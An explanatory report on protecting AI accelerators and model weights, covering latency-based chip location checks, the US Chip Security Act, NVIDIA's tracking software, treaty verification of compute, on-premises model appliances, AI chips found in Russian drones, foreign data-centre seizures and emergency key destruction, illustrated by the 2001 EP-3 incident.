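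An inspector who can't visit can measure how long an accelerator takes to reply. Light in an optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. If a server sends a question and receives a signed reply 10 milliseconds later, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way:

5 milliseconds × 200 km per millisecond = 1,000 km

The accelerator is therefore within about 1,000 km of the server. It may be much closer, because cables rarely run straight, and routers and the accelerator itself take time to respond. These delays make an accelerator seem further away than it is, so an honest owner may sometimes fail the test. A cheat can slow a reply down but can't make light travel faster. (Radio signals through air do travel about half as fast again as light in fibre. A cautious inspector would allow for up to 1,500 km.)

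A server in Singapore can test whether an accelerator is still nearby by timing its replies. Hong Kong is about 2,600 km away, so a round trip through fibre would take at least 26 milliseconds, and a reply within 5 milliseconds rules it out. Such a reply doesn't rule out Malaysia, which is just across a narrow strait, or another warehouse in Singapore. Moving the accelerator 20 km across town would add only 0.2 milliseconds, which ordinary network traffic can easily hide.

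The limit on reply time has to be tighter near a border that the hardware must not cross. Beijing is about 950 km from Seoul, so a 10-millisecond reply to a server in Seoul could in principle come from Beijing. Using several servers in different places helps, because the accelerator has to be within range of all of them.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, identify the private key as the main weakness. Someone who extracted it could put it in another device near the server and have that device reply while the accelerator ran elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart think the method will probably need better-protected chips before it can withstand attacks by a state. However, it requires no visit, and it can reveal an accelerator's general location without giving the exact address of a sensitive site.

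### The argument over mandatory checks

The US Chip Security Act, first introduced in May 2025, would require some form of verification for AI chips that go abroad. Its sponsors argue in the findings of the original bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), that if the government can detect smuggling, it can relax some export controls and allow larger shipments to partner countries. Buyers in those countries might prefer monitored chips to no chips at all.

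The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes NVIDIA, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says NVIDIA representatives told him the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), which summarises an interview in MIT Technology Review. The representatives put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA didn't respond to the magazine's request for confirmation.

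Both sides may be partly right. It is clearly possible to locate a customer's accelerators when the customer cooperates. Doing it reliably against a smuggler who has opened the machine is much harder, and nobody has shown that it works at scale.

A better objection is that foreign intelligence services and cargo thieves would want the records. The version of the bill in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), which Representative Bill Huizenga offered for the House defence bill in June, would let the Commerce Department keep a list of exported accelerators with the location and current user of each. But the list would also give someone other than the owner a basis for counting the machines, which the ordinary security standards don't provide.

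The June text is milder than the phrase "chip tracking" suggests. Within a year of enactment, Commerce would have to require a mechanism that can reliably verify whether an exported accelerator has gone to a prohibited destination. The mechanism could be any of these:

- regular audits or inventories at the approved site
- regular declarations that every accelerator is accounted for, from a US-headquartered company or another body Commerce considers reliable
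- location checks based on response times
- another method that gives Commerce significant confidence

Commerce could choose different mechanisms for different regions and companies, so some buyers might never have to install location software. The text wouldn't apply to accelerators inside the United States, and it doesn't direct Commerce to require kill switches, physical changes to hardware for location checks, or features that stop a chip outside an approved area. Commerce could also waive the rules if they burdened US competitiveness too much, subject to conditions that include a detailed notice to Congress. These limits address much of NVIDIA's earlier objection to remote shutdown, since a failed location check would produce a report and leave the accelerator running.

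The audit option has a serious gap. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" inspections needn't be random or at short notice, so an owner could rearrange the hardware before the visit. Rehman disclaims any legal expertise, but the alleged dummy servers support the criticism. Commerce could fix this in its regulations by requiring short notice, a random sample and a test with the power on.

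The Commerce Department probably wouldn't have enough staff to make many site visits. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the committee's version of the bill would add work for ten full-time employees and cost $12 million from 2026 to 2031. Those ten would also write the rules, process licences and look for unlicensed exporters. Commerce would presumably have to leave most of the counting to companies and software.

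Location checks would probably have exposed the scheme that prosecutors describe. A dummy server can't reply, and a server in China would reply too slowly to a query sent from Southeast Asia. The company could have blamed faults or network trouble for a while, but that would hardly have been plausible for thousands of servers at once. Written declarations would have been weaker evidence, since the indictment alleges false documents. Their value would also depend on whether the company making them controlled the machines.

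The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to none on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* page. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* cites unnamed sources who say that the last congressional leader whose consent the bill needed agreed on 3 December to attach it to the annual defence bill, and that its text had changed little. As of 4 December, Congress had not yet passed the defence bill. If it does so in December and keeps the one-year deadline, exporters may not have to comply until late 2027.

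### NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence

NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence, announced in December 2025, can already do part of this. NVIDIA described it as "opt-in" software for managing data centres. It runs a small program on each server that reports on the accelerators' temperature, power use, faults and workload. According to Converge Digest, it also checks the accelerators' identities with NVIDIA's confidential computing tools. NVIDIA has published the program's source code, so customers can see what it collects.

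On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA made tracking software compulsory for some overseas customers. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that certain foreign cloud providers specialising in AI will have to use the software to verify which chips they have, and where, for Commerce Department audits. NVIDIA will also check customers' sites after delivery. The company says the software covers more than 100,000 data centre GPUs.

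The location reported for an accelerator is only approximate, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*. It may be enough to show which country the accelerator is in, but the site still needs its own inventory to detect a move to another building.

The program also runs on a server that the customer controls. A dishonest customer may not be able to forge an accelerator's signature, but can switch the program off. NVIDIA's response to that matters more than the technology. It could refuse to sell to a customer whose accelerators stop reporting, which would be a strong threat while its chips are scarce. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company hasn't disclosed how it will enforce the rule or what the penalties are.

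Even perfect location data wouldn't show who is using an accelerator. A company that can't import one may be able to rent one over the internet while the machine stays where it should be. The Commerce Department took a first step against this in November with a rule on Chinese firms' remote access to large clusters, but that involves checking customers rather than hardware.

### Verifying a treaty between rivals

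If the United States and China agreed to limit the training of AI models, each would want to know where the other's AI chips were, and each would assume that the other might use its whole government to cheat. Scher and Thiergart propose starting with low-tech inspections. Foreign inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras, mainly to make sure that declared chips stay on site. These inspections could begin straight away if both governments let the inspectors in.

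Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres. Only a few factories make advanced chips, so inspectors can count them near where they are made. A hidden data centre may be hard to find. A developer can also divide one training run among several sites, so inspectors may have to watch fairly small sites too. Scher and Thiergart give the example that one site might contribute 5,000 chips.

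Keeping 5,000 accelerators inside a building is probably much easier than keeping a model's weights inside. In GB300 compute trays they would weigh about 36 tonnes:

5,000 ÷ 4 × 29 kg = 36,250 kg

The missing trays would fill at least two trucks, and inspectors at a portal can open every truck. Their removal would also leave 1,250 gaps in the racks. A copy of the weights can leave on one drive or through a network cable, while the original stays in place and every count remains correct. Hardware removal is easier to detect than weight copying only when the diversion is large. A state that wants a single accelerator to take apart in a laboratory can hide it nearly as easily as a drive.

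Counting accelerators can't show what they are computing. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes devices on the network cables that record evidence of each job. Inspectors could later demand a random selection of those records and check them in an isolated room, without taking any secrets out.

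The design only works if somebody guards the hardware, because the owner could otherwise secretly run a second cable around the recording device and make its records worthless. Cankaya therefore makes access control, guarding and inspection a precondition. Inspectors would continuously monitor the perimeter, who enters and leaves, and which machines those people touch. They would also periodically check a random sample of seals and other components. Seals and hardware keys would help, but the design never relies on them alone, because Cankaya doubts that anyone will soon be able to guarantee detection of tampering by a state.

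Cankaya also argues that a treaty doesn't need perfect detection, because a cheating government wants to stay hidden. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of getting caught, multiplied by the loss from getting caught, exceeds the gain. If a government would lose twenty times as much from exposure as it gains by removing one machine, it breaks even at a 5 per cent chance of detection. An inspector can reach that chance by checking 50 machines out of 1,000, although a 95 per cent chance of finding the missing one would require checking 950. The argument is much weaker for a government that doesn't mind being found out or expects to finish before anyone reacts.

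Innocent faults make it harder to prove that the hardware is still on site, because a failed signature may come from cheating or a broken component. A government that treats every fault as a violation would soon end the treaty. Cankaya wants both sides to agree beforehand on a series of increasingly intrusive checks that ends in a clear finding. The host government also worries that foreign inspectors could be spies, so it might insist on teams from different backgrounds that watch one another.

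*Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne, 2025) suggests combining electronic and physical evidence. The accelerators would attest to their identities, tamper-evident cameras and access logs would record what happened around them, and outsiders could check all three. If an accelerator stopped responding at 03:10, an inspector could check who had entered the hall and what the cameras had recorded in the minutes before. If the footage showed a tray leaving but its accelerators kept replying, the inspector would know to look for a relay.

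Cameras without this kind of access are much less useful to an inspector. In the dummy-server case, surveillance cameras recorded two men preparing the fakes, and prosecutors later published the images. The footage would have helped the inspectors only if they had seen it before they walked into the warehouse.

Much of the technology exists, but Aarne argues that regulators can't mandate it and governments can't write it into an agreement until somebody sets precise standards. NIST's draft on AI data centres doesn't yet provide them. A standard would have to specify who holds the cameras' signing keys, how long the footage is kept and how quickly an inspector can get it, because if the owner controls all three, the inspector still has to trust the owner.

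## Systems at sites their owner cannot guard

Like a treaty inspector, the owner of a machine or model may distrust whoever controls the place where it operates. An AI company may install its model at a bank, an army may fly one over enemy territory, and a cloud provider may build in a country whose government could later take over the site. The owner can't rely on fences and guards, because the people it worries about may control these places.

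### Appliances on a customer's premises

Outposts is AWS's range of racks and servers for customers who want its cloud services in their own buildings. Each rack comes with tamper detection and a lockable door, but AWS makes the customer responsible for the rack's physical security. AWS also forbids changes to the building that would make it harder for its staff to service or remove the rack.

AWS encrypts everything stored on an Outpost, and nobody can decrypt it without a removable device called the Nitro Security Key. Destroying the device therefore cryptographically erases the whole machine. When the contract for a rack ends, an AWS crew switches off the rack, and either the customer or the crew destroys the device. A customer returning a single server destroys the device before shipping the server, and has to use an AWS label that identifies that server.

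This works well for a planned return but less well for a theft. A thief who takes the whole machine probably takes the device too, so the owner can no longer destroy it. Some protection remains because, according to AWS's *The components of the Nitro System*, the device works together with a security chip and checks on the startup software. AWS rates uncontrolled physical access as a high risk, but it emphasises that customers could lose the key and be unable to read their own data. A vandal could cause that by pulling out the device and throwing it away.

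A supplier that installs a proprietary model on a customer's premises has to protect the weights from the customer as well. In April 2026 Google announced new ways to run its Gemini models on customers' premises, including a fully disconnected system on Google-supplied hardware. *Google's Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026) describes a version from the cloud company Cirrascale that runs on a Dell-built machine with eight NVIDIA accelerators and confidential computing.

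According to the article's headline, the model vanishes when someone pulls the plug. That would be true if the weights were held only in volatile memory. But a machine without a network connection can't download the model again after a power cut, so it needs an encrypted copy nearby, or somebody has to bring one. Anyone judging the appliance's security needs to know where that copy is and what releases its key.

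The customer and the supplier also need different keys. Google Cloud offers customers of its disconnected system at least two layers of encryption for their data, with keys they can manage themselves. Those keys can keep Google out of the customer's files. The key to Gemini's weights, by contrast, has to be one that the customer's machine can use but the customer can never read.

Dell Technologies calls NVIDIA's confidential computing a critical element of its design for on-premises Gemini. The server it names, the PowerEdge XE9780, uses Intel Xeon 6 processors, one of the families that TEE.fail attacked. The attack may not work on this appliance, but a dishonest customer could spend months trying in a locked room.

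Certificates don't establish that a model is safe from the customer, since they mostly concern the customer's data. Google Cloud also has a smaller disconnected appliance with US Defense Department accreditation at Impact Level 5, the highest level for sensitive but unclassified information. That accreditation is good evidence of how well the machine protects government files, but much weaker evidence of whether a determined buyer could extract a model from it.

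Failed drives can cause a dispute, because a drive may hold both the customer's records and the supplier's weights, and neither side will want the other to keep it. The simplest solution is to destroy the drive on the customer's premises while both sides watch. For a disconnected appliance, the contract also needs the inspection and loss-reporting terms used in a prototype loan, because the supplier won't otherwise notice that a machine is missing.

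### Drones and other systems that move

A container data centre is a whole site in a box that a crane can load onto a truck. The key service should therefore be outside the box, or the operators should take a removable key with them when they leave. Delivery robots and self-driving cars leave their owner's premises every day, so a departure can't serve as an alarm.

The best-documented losses of mobile AI hardware come from the war in Ukraine. Ukrainian investigators have repeatedly found NVIDIA's Jetson Orin, a small computer for robots and cameras, in Russian weapons. Khrystoforov (2025), in *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reveals contents of new Shahed drone with AI*, describes one from a drone shot down in June 2025 that also carried an infrared camera. Investigators had already found the same module in the V2U, another drone. According to UNITED24 Media, most of the V2U's other parts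 were Chinese. Ukrainian intelligence named one Russian and two Chinese companies as key suppliers.

The module also turned up in a new cruise missile, the S-71. Levytska (2026), in *Ukrainian intelligence identifies AI module in new Russian missile*, quotes the intelligence agency as saying only that the module "may indicate" the use of AI. That caution is sensible, because the presence of a general-purpose computer doesn't show what it is used for. The agency can still use the find to trace suppliers and argue for tighter sanctions, as ArmyInform's *Nvidia Jetson Microcomputer Found in Russia’s New Monokhrom Missile* (2026) explains.

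Investigators learned far more from the Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing drone. One killed three people in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* summarises a New York Times investigation, which found that the modules from this attack and from intact test drones had no encryption. Investigators could look at the terrain images that the drones used for navigation and read the code that listed what they were trained to attack. Petrol stations were among the targets, according to Mint's *Is Russia using Nvidia minicomputers to power AI drones?*

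A Ukrainian adviser quoted by TechRadar had inferred that drones were becoming autonomous from one that carried only a camera and a computer. The recovered software is much stronger evidence. Encryption might have hidden the software, but investigators could still have identified the parts and examined the rest of the aircraft. JAPCC's *Drone Forensics* lists flight logs, sensors and the memory in GPS chips and flight controllers as sources of information about launch sites, flight profiles and supply links.

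Even a readable module didn't show how it had reached Russia. NVIDIA told the New York Times that it doesn't sell Jetson computers there and can't track resales. The circuit board was stamped "Made in China", which doesn't identify the buyer. Without a record of each sale, the serial number on a captured module can identify the first buyer at most.

Software is harder to protect on a drone than on a server, because a drone that flies without radio contact can't fetch its key from a distant service. The owner can load the key into volatile memory before launch, so that it disappears when the power fails. But a crash that leaves the battery intact would also leave the key in memory, and a brief power fault in flight could erase the key and disable the drone. As with drives in a data centre, each drone should at least have its own key.

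### Data centres on foreign soil

A government can take over a data centre without moving the racks. It can send soldiers, as Myanmar's army did in 2021, or use a decree or a court order. It can also pressure the operator by refusing visas to the operator's engineers or threatening the site's electricity supply. The machines already have power and cooling, so they can keep running for the government. A location check would not detect the takeover, because the accelerators would still be at their approved site.

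Contracts, treaties and insurance can help discourage a takeover or compensate the owner afterwards, but they would not recover a copy of the weights. A contract may send disputes to arbitration in a neutral country, and many investment treaties require a government to compensate foreign owners whose property it takes. An owner can also buy political risk insurance.

Some governments offer stronger legal protection. Estonia keeps copies of important state data in Luxembourg under a 2017 agreement that gives the premises protection similar to an embassy's. Saudi Arabia published a draft law in 2025 that would allow comparable arrangements for foreign data centres. These promises help in ordinary legal disputes, but they depend on the host continuing to honour them.

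In 2024 the US Commerce Department created an export programme under which approved foreign data centres can receive accelerators without a separate licence for each shipment. Their operators have to meet security requirements, submit reports and accept on-site reviews. If a host government seized such a site, the US could cut off new chips, spare parts and support. This is a serious threat to a country that wants the next generation of hardware, but less so if the country thinks it already has enough.

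The argument is most important for the Gulf, because the planned sites are so large. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. If all of that power went to GB300 racks at 135 kilowatts each:

5,000,000 kilowatts ÷ 135 kilowatts ≈ 37,000 racks

At 72 accelerators per rack, that is about 2.7 million. Cooling and other equipment would reduce the number, and the campus will take years to build. But a company that relied on the campus could have a large share of its computing in one foreign jurisdiction.

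David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, argued in 2025 that smuggling from such sites was easy to detect because AI racks are huge and an inspector can count them. Counting racks is a good way to detect large-scale diversion, but it doesn't deal with a takeover or with someone copying the weights.

Supporters of the Gulf projects also argue that the region would otherwise buy Chinese technology, and that reliance on American chips gives Washington influence. Critics reply that American companies would also depend on their hosts, who could demand concessions by threatening to interrupt the companies' computing. Host governments may also be unable to prevent attacks like the March 2026 drone strikes on AWS sites in the Middle East.

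Gulf governments seem unlikely to seize a data centre outright while they want to attract foreign companies and buy more chips, because a seizure would ruin their chances of doing either. But a data centre may operate for decades, and relations between governments can change much faster. Owners should probably worry more about how much they would lose in a takeover than about the chance of one in any given year.

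### What happened aboard the EP-3

If the owner learns that a takeover is coming, the last measure is emergency destruction. One of the most detailed public accounts of such an attempt is about a US Navy EP-3, a plane that collected radio and radar signals. On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with it over the South China Sea, and the damaged plane landed at a Chinese air base on Hainan Island with 24 people aboard.

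The Navy later released a censored investigation, which found it "highly probable" that classified material had been compromised, according to CBS News' *China 'Likely' Saw U.S. Secrets*. Edward Snowden leaked a fuller account, the U.S. Navy and NSA's *10th Anniversary Edition EP 3 Damage Assessment*, which the government never declassified. It became public with The Intercept's *Snowden Documents Reveal Scope of Secrets Exposed to China* (2017).

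Based on the times in the joint review, the crew had 29 minutes between the collision and the landing, and about 26 more before they left the plane. (The Intercept gives 40 minutes for the flight.) They spent the first few minutes preparing to bail out. The review concluded that they still had time to throw everything sensitive into the sea, while the censored investigation emphasised that they were in shock and had very little time. Both may be right, because throwing out a laptop takes seconds, but a crew in shock may be slow to decide to do it.

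| What the crew tried | What happened |
|---|---|
| Hit three laptops with the plane's fire axe | Probably destroyed one hard drive. The crew threw out that laptop and one other |
| Threw a portable computer to the floor | The drive probably survived, because the same treatment did no damage in a laboratory |
| Smashed displays and controls | The more important tuners and signal processors survived |
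| Used a metal box of cryptographic keys as a hammer | The box burst open, and the crew lost time gathering its contents |
| Cut the power to a satellite radio | The radio lost its stored frequencies, and an officer had to remember the right one to report the landing |

The axe was a dull hatchet about 40 cm long, meant for cutting a way out of the plane. The crew never looked at the written instructions on board. Only one of the 24 had ever taken part in an in-flight destruction drill, and eight had received no training in it. The review called the lack of training the primary cause of the loss.

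Poor communication made things worse. The squadron's plan required the crew to destroy classified material before landing in hostile territory, but to let it sink if the plane came down in deep water. The officer responsible for intercepted communications thought the plane was going to ditch and decided not to throw the material out. Another officer, who was supposed to coordinate the crew's response but was busy swinging the axe and throwing things out of the hatch, knew that the pilot had decided to land but didn't tell the others.

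After the plane landed, nobody searched the cabin, and the mission commander left believing that the sensitive material had been destroyed. Investigators later concluded that China had probably copied the hard drives of two computers and then shattered them. The Congressional Research Service's *China-U.S. Aircraft Collision Incident of April 2001* (2001) notes that the two governments disagreed over whether China had any right to inspect the plane. China inspected it anyway and returned it in pieces. A company would have even weaker grounds to object to an inspection of its data centre, which is subject to the host country's laws from the start.

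The encryption equipment fared much better than the rest, even though the crew left devices and some keys on board. Its designers had assumed that an enemy would eventually capture some of it. The military normally changed the keys every day, and it replaced all but one of the exposed keys within 15 hours. The exception was a worldwide GPS key with 250,000 users, which took nearly two weeks to replace, according to The Intercept. An AI company that used one key for the same model on every customer's appliance would similarly have to replace that key for every customer if a single appliance went missing.

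The crew had also brought far more than it needed, including almost a month's worth of future keys. Its inventory was so incomplete that investigators learned of some items only when the plane came back.

### What to erase first, and who decides

An AI site needs an order of destruction that staff can follow while frightened and short of time:

1. Delete the keys to the stored weights, including any copies on site. This can take less than a second.
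2. Cut the power to the servers, so that the readable weights in their memory disappear. Staff need a switch that also disconnects the batteries and generators, because these would otherwise keep the machines running.
3. Destroy anything readable without a key, such as printed documents and unencrypted drives.
4. Damage the accelerators only if there is time left and the owner has decided beforehand that it's worth the cost.

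The physical work comes late because it is so slow. Suppose a site has one shredder that takes 20 seconds per drive and the 9,000 drives of the earlier example:

9,000 × 20 seconds = 180,000 seconds = 50 hours

Staff would not finish the destruction before soldiers got in. They should keep one line to the owner open until the end so they can report what they have and haven't destroyed. A coordinator with no other task should track the work and search the site afterwards if it is safe.

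On the EP-3, the mission commander had final responsibility for destruction, and the crew's safety came first. A data centre should also put its staff's safety first, and it needs someone on every shift who can order destruction without calling headquarters.

The two-person rule is unsuitable for erasing the key here, because an attacker who detained one of the two people could stop the erasure. If the owner has a backup of the key in another country, erasing the local copy by mistake interrupts service for only a few hours, so it is reasonable to let one person do it. Destroying hardware or the only copy of some data should still require two people.

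The owner can also delete the keys remotely, so local staff don't have to do it under armed threat. An attacker may cut the network cable first, so the site could be set up to erase its keys and shut down after a fixed time without contact. A one-hour limit could let an ordinary cable fault shut down the whole site, while a three-day limit would give an attacker three days to work on running machines.

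### When a court orders the seizure

Emergency destruction can be a crime if the people who come to seize the system have a valid court order. US federal law makes it an offence to destroy property to prevent an authorised seizure, punishable by up to five years in prison. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation can bring up to 20 years. Other countries have similar laws, and a company's local employees may face charges even if somebody abroad gave the instruction.

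Investigators may seize a company's machines while investigating someone else. In June 2011 FBI agents raided a data centre in Reston, Virginia, and took equipment belonging to DigitalOne, a Swiss hosting company. The New York Times reported that the agents were interested in one of DigitalOne's customers, but the raid also took other customers' websites offline. DigitalOne had no employees at the site. An AI company that rented space without keeping staff there might learn of a seizure only when its servers stopped responding.

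The emergency plan therefore needs a separate procedure for court orders. Staff ask to see the order, call the company's lawyer, and erase nothing unless the lawyer confirms they may. They can explain that the machines also hold other customers' data and offer to copy only what the order covers. If the officers still take the hardware, staff should record the serial numbers and the condition of the seals, as they would for any other handover.

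Automatic protections complicate this, because a tamper-responding cover might erase its keys when officers lift the server out of the rack, and a prosecutor could suspect the company of having arranged the erasure. The company would be in a better position if it had installed the cover years earlier and its staff warned the officers before they touched the machine. A backup key in a safe place also helps, because the court can still order the company to decrypt the data. Losing the local key then only delays access to the evidence, although a court could forbid even that delay.

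The hardest case is when a government uses its own courts to seize a foreign company's model. The order may be valid under local law, and employees on site could go to prison for resisting it. No emergency plan can solve this problem once officers have arrived, so the company has to decide in advance what it is willing to keep at the site.

### What to leave at such a site

One option is to keep the most valuable weights in the owner's home country and let foreign customers use the model over a network. A host government could then seize the local hardware but not the model. This makes responses somewhat slower and doesn't work for customers without a network connection or for drones without radio contact.

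An owner can also accept that the hardware may be lost but protect the data by encrypting it and holding the keys elsewhere. This should be enough against burglars, and probably against police who unplug a server and carry it off. It is much less certain to work against a state that takes over a running machine and has the time and equipment to attack it. An owner that does this for a frontier model is relying on confidential computing to withstand the kind of physical attack that Intel and AMD exclude from their promises.

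The remaining option is to accept both losses and send only a model that the owner could tolerate someone else having. This is the realistic choice for most drones and for many appliances in untrustworthy places. The U.S. Navy and NSA reached a similar view about one of the EP-3's laptops, whose software could do far more than the mission required, and recommended a system tailored to the job. Likewise, a drone that inspects power lines needs only a small model that recognises damaged cables, so its owner has no reason to install a more capable one.
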